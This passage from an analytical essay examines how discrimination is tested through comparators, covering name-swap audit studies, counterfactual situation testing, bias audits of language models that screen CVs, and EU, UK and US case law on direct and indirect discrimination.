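Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks". A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change one part of it, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each part has its effect only in combination with the others, so it may not have the same effect once the researcher has altered them.

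Some invented callback rates show how far this objection goes:

| | Wealthy address | Poor address |
|---|---|---|
| **White-sounding name** | 12% | 9% |
| **Black-sounding name** | 10% | 4% |

Changing the name lowers an applicant's rate by 2 percentage points at the wealthy address and by 5 at the poor one, so the name has no single effect. The separate effects of name and address also do not add up to their combined effect. Starting from the top-left cell, changing only the name lowers the rate by 2 points and changing only the address lowers it by 3, but changing both lowers it by 8.

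Each figure still measures the effect of a definite element, so Sen and Wasow's method works for a complainant who can say which element counted against her. For example, a woman who believes an employer rejects people with her dialect can test that. The method does not measure how much she has lost through race as a whole, which an adjusted comparison requires.

### Whether an adjusted comparator answers the objection

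Álvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparator as their response to Kohler-Hausmann. They agree with her that a comparator with the complainant's own record ignores how race shaped that record, but they disagree with her hostility to causal models and complain that she offers no alternative. Their earlier abstract, from 2022, describes counterfactual situation testing as a tool that puts the "Kohler-Hausmann Critique" into practice.

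Their reply addresses the second step of her argument, because the comparator's record now changes along with his race, but it doesn't address the fourth. The law school model still has a variable for race, with arrows leading to grades and test scores, which is the kind of diagram that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Similarly, the auditor still flips a variable for sex after replacing Mike with Vincent, although flipping it now has different effects.

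The complaint that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative method is fair, but the lack of one does not show that the existing method measures what it is meant to measure. She defines discrimination as an act that relies on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way, and she deliberately leaves open both what the categories consist of and what is objectionable. An auditor with 5,000 loan files cannot do much with that definition.

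Clara's case suggests how an auditor could keep the adjustment without claiming that Vincent is the man Clara would have been. The auditor can argue instead that 12 papers by someone looking after a small child show as much ability as 18 by someone who is not, and that the university should therefore treat the two candidates alike. This is an openly moral claim of the kind Kohler-Hausmann asks for. It still requires causal evidence, because someone has to estimate how many fewer papers people write when they look after a child. But the hours parents spend on childcare vary among women and among men, so researchers can study the effect of those hours without deciding what Clara would be like as a man.

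The same approach can work at the bank if the complainant can identify a particular wrong. Suppose an earlier employer paid her 12,000 less than men in the same job. Adding back the 12,000, and the 0.3 of it that she would have saved, gives her a salary of 92,000 and a balance of 27,600. She then scores 230,000 points, and the bank would approve the loan. The weakness is that many losses leave no such record, such as the loss to a woman whose teachers talked her out of engineering. To put a figure on her loss, the auditor would again need a model of how sex affects a person's life, which would face the objection already raised against such models.

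Some philosophers defend the counterfactual itself. In *How I Would Have Been Differently Treated*, Michele Loi, Francesco Nappo and Eleonora Viganò (2023) build on Kusner and colleagues' work and argue that a counterfactual condition is necessary for discrimination. An act could meet that condition without being discriminatory, so much of Kohler-Hausmann's case is compatible with their argument. She cites an expert's calculation, from the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, that an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance above 95% if the university had treated him as African-American. Even if that is true, she says, it does not settle whether Harvard wronged him.

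The two positions conflict over cases in which nobody can state the counterfactual clearly. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that how a police force distributes its officers can be discriminatory even though no one can say what a neighbourhood it polices would be like with a different racial history. If a true counterfactual were necessary, a complainant from that neighbourhood could never prove her claim. That seems a serious drawback of the requirement, unless a looser counterfactual will do, such as how the force treats other places with similar crime rates.

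### The same CV under another name

Experiments with CVs are the hardest case for the critics, because they seem to do what Kohler-Hausmann calls impossible. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that researchers widely consider audit studies of this kind a gold standard for detecting discrimination. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly assigned each CV a name common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or one common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names, or about one in 10, and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, or about one in 15.

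A CV on which researchers change only the name is an altered copy, because the rest of the record stays fixed. It is not a matched peer, since the applicant does not exist and the employer's answer comes from an experiment rather than past records. It is not a counterfactual representative either, since constructing one would mean working out which school an applicant named Lakisha would have attended and which jobs she would have held as a white woman. The altered copy is still informative because it tests how the employer reacts to a name and makes no claim about what a person's life would have been. For the same reason, it can reveal only discrimination that depends on the name.

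Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into a general procedure for software that scores applicants. The auditor replaces the protected attributes and their close proxies with those of the favoured group, leaves qualifications alone and runs the software again. The bias in one decision is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where *s(x)* is the original score and *s(x′)* the score of the altered copy. Barach points out that this requires neither a measure of similarity nor a causal model. In a test on American census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of those that had harmed someone. That success is largely built in, because Barach counts a decision as harmful if it changes when the auditor makes the same alterations. He also found that correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the groups' success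 rates close enough to meet the four-fifths rule, because qualifications themselves carry traces of sex and race.

Tests with live applicants have to match far more than a CV. Kohler-Hausmann describes a study of bargaining over new cars in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman chose testers aged 28 to 32 with similar education and average looks. They dressed the testers alike, gave them a script and sent them to dealers in similar rented cars. The economist James Heckman objects that testers may still differ in ways that only the decision-maker notices. Suppose two groups make the same impression on average, but one group's impressions vary more, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.8. If an employer applies the same standard to everyone and hires only people who come across at least 1 point better than average, about 16% of the more varied group will succeed, compared with about 11%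 of the other.

### What a name tells an employer

A name can suggest more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which Black-sounding names led people to make assumptions about social class, and others in which such names led people to suspect a criminal record. Researchers who want to isolate race usually treat these assumptions as a nuisance and try to remove them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the assumptions are part of perceiving someone as Black, so removing them removes part of the effect of race.

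Both sides can agree on an experiment with a third set of names. Suppose employers call back 10% of applicants whose white-sounding names suggest a wealthy family, 8% of those whose white-sounding names suggest a poor one, and 6% of those with Black-sounding names. The 2-point gap between the two white groups looks like class prejudice, which would give the applicants with working-class names no claim under the EU directives. The gap between the first group and the Black applicants is 4 points. An employer might attribute 2 of those points to class as well, but race still led to the refusal if the employer assumed an applicant was poor because she seemed to be Black. To find out whether employers made that assumption, a researcher would have to ask them what they inferred from each name.

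Employers may interpret the same evidence of wealth differently depending on an applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a study that tells prosecutors that a Black and a white person were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Prosecutors would still see the two differently, because they would expect a Black arrestee there but not a white one. Employers, in turn, could find an expensive private school more surprising on a Black applicant's CV than on a white applicant's. Adding the same evidence of wealth to every CV would therefore show how employers treat wealthy Black applicants, which is worth knowing, but it would not remove class from the perception of race in general.

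### Language models that read CVs

Swapping names is much easier when a language model reads the CVs, because the researcher can run the same file many times. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned applicant identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications but gave Black men lower scores. With a fixed cut-off for hiring, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

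Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite racial preference. They added realistic details to the instructions, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The models, which again included GPT-4o, then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Similarly, in *AgentFairBench*, Sonnet selected Black women more often than white men.

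Newer models have replaced those in the two 2025 studies, so the figures may no longer apply. The disagreement about Black men matters more, because it suggests that a name's effect on a model depends on the rest of the text. That fits Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view that race changes how a reader interprets everything else in a file. Auditors should therefore test the model with the employer's actual instructions and job description rather than a generic prompt.

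Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated the whole test in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models wrote 100 CVs with no sign of the applicant's identity, then produced nine altered versions that signalled traits such as sex, age, place of residence, language or disability, but not race. A smaller model, trained to measure how closely texts match in meaning, ranked the CVs for five jobs. None of the alterations changed the scores or the shortlist beyond the researchers' limits. Two other measures, of how far applicants moved in the ranking and how well it placed qualified people, gave borderline results. One borderline result concerned the neutral CVs, so such a result in this test does not necessarily indicate bias.

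A model asked to add a sign of disability to a CV may also make the applicant sound less experienced, and the two versions would then differ in more than the researcher intended. Yashwant and colleagues try to prevent this by writing the qualifications first and telling the model to preserve them. They also recommend writing and ranking the CVs with models from different families, in case a model ranks CVs written in its own style higher.

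A rejected applicant could run the same kind of test on her own CV if the employer gave her access to the system. If changing only the name turned the rejection into an interview, she would have strong evidence that the system had responded to the name, and the employer could not explain the difference by her qualifications. If the result stayed the same, the system might still have marked her down for a two-year gap in employment that she spent looking after a child. The test would not show this, because the gap appears in both versions of the CV.

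## Which comparisons discrimination law accepts

A rejected applicant who resubmits the same CV under another name and gets an interview has the kind of comparison courts accept most readily. An applicant marked down for spending two years looking after a child has a harder task, because she wants the court to compare her with someone whose record is different. The law usually treats the first complaint as direct discrimination and the second as indirect, and uses a different comparison for each.

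The EU definition of direct discrimination compares the claimant's treatment with how someone else "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC of 29 June 2000* (2000), which covers race and ethnic origin, uses this wording. So do the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, whose definition is reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), and the 2004 directive that would apply to the bank's complainant. "Is" covers a present colleague or customer, and "has been" covers someone from the past, such as the man who held the claimant's job before her. "Would be" allows a hypothetical person, so a woman who is the only applicant for a job can still argue that the employer would have hired a man like her.

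The people being compared must be in comparable situations, and judges decide which situations count as comparable. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case against CHEZ, an electricity company that had placed its meters six or seven metres up in mostly Roma districts of Bulgarian towns and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because people in those districts had tampered with meters. The Court held that all customers of the same distributor in a town were in a comparable situation, whatever their district. If it had compared only customers in districts with a reputation for tampering, it would mostly have compared Roma districts with one another and found no difference. Matching loan applicants on postcode can hide discrimination in the same way.

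### A man with the same record

In Britain, section 23 of the Equality Act 2010 requires that there be "no material difference" between the claimant's circumstances and the comparator's. The leading case, *Shamoon* (House of Lords, 2003), came from Northern Ireland under an earlier law with a similar rule. Joan Shamoon, a police chief inspector, lost her role in appraising junior officers after some of them complained about how she did it. She compared herself with two male chief inspectors who still carried out appraisals, but the judges rejected them as comparators because neither had faced complaints. The right comparator was a male chief inspector who had faced similar complaints, and she had no evidence that her superiors would have treated such a man better.

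Tribunals can still use evidence of how people who are not exact matches were treated. In a case brought by Angela Vento, a probationary constable dismissed for alleged dishonesty, the tribunal looked at how the force had treated other officers in different kinds of trouble. It inferred from those cases that the force would not have dismissed a man in her position, and the appeal tribunal approved the method.

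Suppose a loan committee refuses a woman with a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 24,000. It has approved a man with 78,000 and 24,000 after he agreed to close a credit card, and refused a man with 84,000 and 25,000 who had missed several payments. Neither man matches her exactly, but the first case suggests that the committee will accommodate a man who earns slightly less than she does, and the missed payments explain why it refused the second man. A tribunal could infer that the committee would have lent to a man with her record. Situation testing also uses imperfect neighbours, but it would count one approval and one refusal, whereas a tribunal asks why the committee made each decision.

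The hypothetical comparator in discrimination law is therefore a held-fixed comparator. It is easy to confuse with the counterfactual representative because neither has to exist. For the bank's complainant, the legal comparator is a man with 80,000 and 24,000, whom the bank would also refuse under its formula. Her counterfactual representative has 95,000 and 29,700, a difference any lender would call material. Her claim of direct discrimination fails even if the law allows hypothetical comparators.

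Courts refuse to hold a circumstance fixed when it is the protected attribute under another name. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (House of Lords, 1990), a swimming pool let pensioners in free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but the state pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only he had to pay. The council wanted to compare men and women of the same pension status, but the judges compared a man of 61 with a woman of 61 and found direct discrimination. Salary does not stand in for sex in this way, because many women earn more than many men.

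The choice of comparator sometimes matters little. Lord Nicholls suggested in *Shamoon* that a tribunal may do better to ask first why the employer acted as it did. If the employer acted because the claimant was a woman, it usually follows that it would have treated a man better.

### Similarly situated employees in the United States

American employment cases rely more heavily on real comparators. Many follow the framework the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). If an employer rejects a qualified minority applicant and the job stays open, the applicant has a prima facie case, and the employer must then give a reason for the rejection. José Fernando Lousada Arochena, a judge in Galicia, Spain, explains in *Proving Discrimination* that the claimant does not automatically win if that reason is unconvincing. Under the EU directives, by contrast, an employer facing a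 prima facie case must prove that there was no discrimination.

In the United States, an employee who alleges discrimination in discipline or dismissal usually points to a colleague whom the employer treated better. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that the two must be "similarly situated in all material respects". Ordinarily, this means they engaged in the same basic conduct under the same policy, had the same supervisor and shared a similar employment history. Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the electric shock that was part of her Taser training. She compared herself with two white officers whom the department gave 90 days to improve after they failed fitness tests. The court rejected the comparison, partly because different policies applied and partly because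 the men could train for another test.

Her claim still survived, because later in 2019 a panel of the same court held that her other evidence, taken together, was enough for a jury to infer discrimination. In *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023), the court repeated that a missing comparator need not end a case, because the final question is whether the evidence as a whole points to discrimination. The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) ended an extra requirement that some courts had imposed on claimants from majority groups, but it left the framework in place.

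American law also has a counterfactual test that holds the record fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that courts looking for the cause of a dismissal should "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. If a man was dismissed for being attracted to men, a court changes his sex and keeps the attraction to men, without considering how his life would have gone had he been born a woman.

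### Comparing groups and asking for a justification

A claim of indirect discrimination starts with a comparison between groups, often based on statistics. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice told national judges to check whether the figures cover enough people, whether they reflect chance or a short-term effect, and whether they appear significant. The case concerned a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, and the Court did not think this gap looked large enough by itself. The bank approves about 61% of men and 39% of women, a gap more than twice as wide. The ratio of the two approval rates is about 0.64, well below the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths rule.

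A group comparison still requires choosing a comparator, because someone must decide who belongs in the groups. Lousada Arochena gives the example of *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The district, near St Louis, had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. If the local labour market included the city, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black, and the expected number of Black hires was about 62. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number about 23. The shortfall was about 6.5 standard deviations in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and the Supreme Court treated more than two or three as suspicious. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide which area was the right one to use.

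EU judges have gradually asked less of claimants who can't get comparative data. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer without an interview, and she wanted to know whom it had hired. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that judges could count a refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court held that a claimant need not produce statistics that she can't access or can access only with difficulty.

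A claimant must still establish some facts, but they only have to make discrimination plausible. According to Lousada Arochena, it is not enough for a claimant to allege sex discrimination and show that she is a woman. Once the claimant has made discrimination plausible, the decision-maker must give an objective reason for its conduct, since it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

### What counterfactual situation testing would prove

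Alvarez and Ruggieri present CST as a way to detect discrimination against an individual. The bank's formula ignores sex, so a claimant would have to allege indirect discrimination, and CST deals with only part of such a claim.

Counterfactual situation testing (CST) assumes a disadvantage to women's salaries and balances and works out the consequences for one woman. It does not establish the group's disadvantage, which the bank's approval rates already show without a causal model.

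In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion exam that minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, for reasons nobody knew. The Court held that candidates had to show that the exam put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage by failing, but they did not have to explain the gap. The employer could defeat a particular claim by showing that the candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not turning up.

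CST requires more than that. For the woman with a salary of 40,000 and a balance of 12,000, CST will probably find no difference, because the bank would also refuse men like her representative. Under *Essop*, she could reply that she failed the same test that most women fail, and a court might not consider whether she would have got the loan until it assessed compensation. The complainant with 80,000 does better under CST, but she has to defend a salary penalty above 7,600, whereas *Essop* would not require her to quantify it.

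The law can also protect people for whom CST has no comparator. The shopkeeper who brought the *CHEZ* case was not Roma, but the Court held that she could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. Her counterfactual representative would be herself, because changing her ethnicity to that of the majority would change nothing.

CST also does not test the justification, but neither does any other comparator. Its name raises a more specific difficulty. Lousada Arochena considers situation tests suitable only for direct discrimination, because their force comes from comparing two people who are alike in everything relevant. If the employer treats them differently, only the suspect characteristic can explain it. CST compares women with men who have more money, so money is an obvious alternative explanation for a difference in refusal rates. Any presumption of discrimination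 therefore has to come from the causal model.

After the approval rates have shown that the bank's rule disadvantages women as a group, CST could still help a court identify which of the refused women would probably have received a loan without the rule. This is useful for setting compensation, because judges have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### The case for adjusting the comparison

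The main legal argument for going further is that discrimination law aims not only at formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, but also at *substantive equality*, which means changing unequal conditions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make this argument about EU law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), where they divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" ones, which accept existing differences between groups as a neutral starting point, and "bias transforming" ones, which don't. On this view, comparing the complainant with a man who has her salary preserves bias, because it treats women's lower pay as neutral. Álvarez and Ruggieri describe the adjusted comparator as applying the goal of substantive equality to a single complaint. They note that the argument is specific to the EU and does not seem to hold for American law.

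European judges have sometimes required people to be treated differently because their situations differ. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), a Jehovah's Witness came second out of 60 in an accountancy exam, but the state refused to appoint him because he had a criminal conviction. He had been convicted for refusing to wear military uniform on religious grounds. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state can discriminate by failing, without good reason, to treat people differently when their situations differ significantly. The court did not ask what record he would have had if he had belonged to another religion, since the file already showed why he had been convicted.

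*Abrahamsson* (Court of Justice, 2000), a ruling on a Swedish university, comes very close to Clara's case. The rule at issue required a professorship to go to a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man, unless the difference between their qualifications was very large. The Court held that EU law did not allow this, but accepted that selectors could use criteria open to both sexes that tend to help women, such as ignoring leave or delays in training caused by looking after children. It said such criteria aim at substantive rather than formal equality.

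Clara would therefore have a stronger case for asking the university to allow for her years of childcare than for asking it to add six papers because she is a woman. A father who had done the same childcare could ask for the same allowance. Unlike the six-paper adjustment, this allowance also avoids the objection that no one can change a person's sex while keeping everything else about them the same.

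Judges are more willing to reconstruct what would have happened without discrimination after a claimant has won. The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive requires that compensation, including back pay and compensation for lost opportunities, put an underpaid worker in the position she would have been in without the discrimination. When Vento won her case, the tribunal estimated a 75% chance that she would otherwise have stayed in the police until retirement, and the Court of Appeal accepted the figure. This resembles the auditor's task, but it corrects only for a wrong the defendant has already been found to have committed. The complainant in the bank case wants to use a similar reconstruction to prove that the bank wronged her, although it didn't set her salary.

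### Two objections from the bank

The bank can object that the adjustment amounts to lowering the cutoff for women from 225,000 points to 181,500. If the bank lent on those terms, a man with 200,000 points would have a straightforward complaint of direct discrimination, with a real woman as his comparator.

Since 1991, American law has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. EU law is somewhat more permissive. A 2000 directive lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin, but it does not require banks to take such measures. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ended an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums, so a fair price that needs the customer's sex as an input would be hard to defend in Europe.

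This objection is strong against using the adjustment as a decision rule. It is weaker against using the adjustment as evidence, because a court that finds indirect discrimination can tell the bank to change its rule for everyone. For example, the bank might have to give less weight to savings or accept a record of paying rent on time. Either change would also help men with small balances.

The other objection is that a lender has good reason to look at income. A woman who earns 80,000 has to repay the loan from 80,000, even if she might have earned 95,000 as a man. EU rules on consumer credit, which apply from November 2026, require lenders to assess income and spending before they lend. The bank would still have to justify its formula. It might struggle to explain why a unit of savings counts five times as much as a unit of salary, or why the threshold is 225,000. If it could show that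 applicants below the threshold often default, her claim would probably fail even if everyone accepted the causal model.

The university has a weaker position because it uses the 12 papers only to judge how good a researcher Clara is, and her childcare may make them a misleading measure. Adjusting an attribute matters more legally when the decision-maker uses it to measure something else than when the decision-maker needs the attribute itself.

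Keeping attributes shaped by earlier discrimination out of the decision is a blunter approach that EU law also uses. The pay directive forbids employers to ask applicants what they earned before, so nobody has to estimate how much of a woman's old salary reflected her sex.

### When nobody suitable exists

Some claims have no sensible comparator, such as that of a woman whom an employer turns away because she is pregnant. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that such a refusal is direct sex discrimination even if no men applied for the job. In *Webb* (1994), it rejected a comparison with a man who is off sick, because pregnancy is not an illness. The British statute requires no comparison, because the test is whether the employer treated the woman "unfavourably", not "less favourably".

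American law kept a comparator for pregnancy for longer. Under a 1978 statute, employers must treat pregnant women like other workers who are "similar in their ability or inability to work", and in *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015) the Supreme Court had to decide which injured drivers a pregnant driver should be compared with. Since 2023 a separate law has required employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnancy, whatever they do for other workers.

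People who belong to two disadvantaged groups can be compared with several other groups, and the choice of comparator can decide the case. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women lost their case over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so Black women were among the first laid off. The trial judge rejected the claim of sex discrimination because the company had employed white women for years, and he would not let the women combine race and sex in one claim. A comparison with white men would have revealed the problem. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Parris* (2016), holding that a rule cannot discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation if it does not discriminate on either ground separately.

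Alvarez and Ruggieri write that the law recognises only multiple discrimination, which a claimant must establish on each ground. They found that separate tests for sex and race missed many of the non-white women flagged by a combined test. For pay, at least, their description of the law is now out of date in the EU. Under the Council of the European Union's text, judges are to take account of sex combined with other grounds, including when they choose the comparator. A Roma woman could then ask to be compared with a man from the majority population, but she may have trouble finding such a man because employers do not have to collect data on grounds other than sex.

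The directive also helps women in jobs that hardly any men do. In *Macarthys v Smith* (1980), a stockroom manager earned £50 a week, while the man who held the job before her had earned £60. The Court of Justice let her compare her pay with his, but it ruled out comparisons with a hypothetical man in equal pay cases. The directive still allows comparison with a predecessor, and a worker who has no real comparator can now use other evidence, such as statistics or an argument about how her employer would have treated a man doing equivalent work. She can also compare herself with workers at other employers if a single source, such as a collective agreement, sets the pay for both jobs.

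This comparison also holds the work fixed, because the hypothetical man does equal work or work of equal value. Employers assess that value by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. A care worker could compare her pay with what her employer would pay a man for work that scores the same on those four factors, but she could not claim what she might have earned as an engineer.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the new comparator. Workers can ask for average pay by sex for their category of work, and judges can order employers to hand over documents. If an employer has failed to meet its transparency duties, it must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has established nothing else. The exception is a breach that was minor and clearly unintentional.

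Most member states missed the deadline of 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported on 18 September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, and that the European Commission had not yet begun formal proceedings against the others. According to Ius Laboris' *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a tracker from an alliance of employment law firms, Finland's parliament approved its law on 11 November, subject to the president's confirmation. Germany and Hungary had missed their expected dates for a bill, and Romania's Senate had rejected one. In a country without such a law, a worker cannot enforce the directive against a private employer, although judges must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

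### The American retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, which start from a comparison of groups. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority and to start repealing rules based on it. That September, the federal employment regulator moved to close its remaining disparate impact complaints. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and a similar change to consumer lending rules followed in July 2026.

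Private claimants can still sue over disparate impact, because an executive order cannot change a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. Claimants will have to collect the evidence themselves, without an agency that can demand the employer's or landlord's records. Claims of direct discrimination are unaffected, so comparisons that hold other characteristics fixed become even more important in American practice.

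### Tests and algorithms in court

Tests that change one trait and hold the rest fixed have succeeded in a growing number of cases. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on one such test on 29 January 2026. An estate agent had repeatedly refused a woman viewings when she used non-German names in an online form, but gave her appointments when she entered the same income, job and household size under names such as "Schmidt". BUG's *Ethnic discrimination*, a collection of cases by a German anti-discrimination organisation, records that the Court accepted this as sufficient evidence of discrimination and held the agent liable as well as landlords. Kirschner (2026) adds that the damages were 3,000 euros, and that the Court considered the false names lawful because she really did want a flat.

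A local court in Hamburg had accepted similar evidence in 2017. A woman's son sent identical enquiries about two flats under invented names. Every enquiry with a Turkish-sounding name got a refusal, and every one with a German-sounding name got an invitation. In both court cases the comparator was an altered copy, as in CV experiments, and the claimants needed no statistics beyond a handful of replies.

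Other courts have less experience with situation tests, and Lousada Arochena knew of no relevant Spanish ruling on them. He suggests that judges should admit these tests only if there was already a suspicion of discrimination, the testers did not provoke the discrimination, and the two testers were alike in every relevant respect. A search through old loan files would easily meet the second condition because nobody provoked the lending decisions. The third condition is the usual problem with matched peers, and counterfactual representatives fail it by design.

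Rulings on algorithms have so far relied on how the system worked. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused a loan for an online purchase. The credit company's scoring system awarded points for sex, first language, age and place of residence. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and the tribunal found discrimination. This is a counterfactual about one person, but it changes only protected attributes that the system scored.

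In 2020, a court in Bologna found that a neutral rule used by the delivery company Deliveroo was indirectly discriminatory. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by how often they missed shifts they had booked, whatever the reason, so riders who were ill or on strike dropped down the ranking like anyone else. The judge based the finding on the design of the ranking alone, without a statistical comparison or a reconstructed record for any rider. In the American case of *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant blames screening software used by many employers. The judge let a claim of age discrimination go ahead on behalf of a large group in May 2025, but was deciding who could join the case and did not consider any comparator.

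No known ruling has accepted a comparator generated by a causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that causal fairness methods have not yet been used outside academia. The rules of evidence do not exclude them, since the 2000 directive lets national law allow claimants to prove indirect discrimination by any means, and experts already give judges estimates of lost earnings. The first claimant to use such a comparator would have to persuade a court that a comparison with a man whose salary is 15,000 higher is relevant to how the bank treated her.
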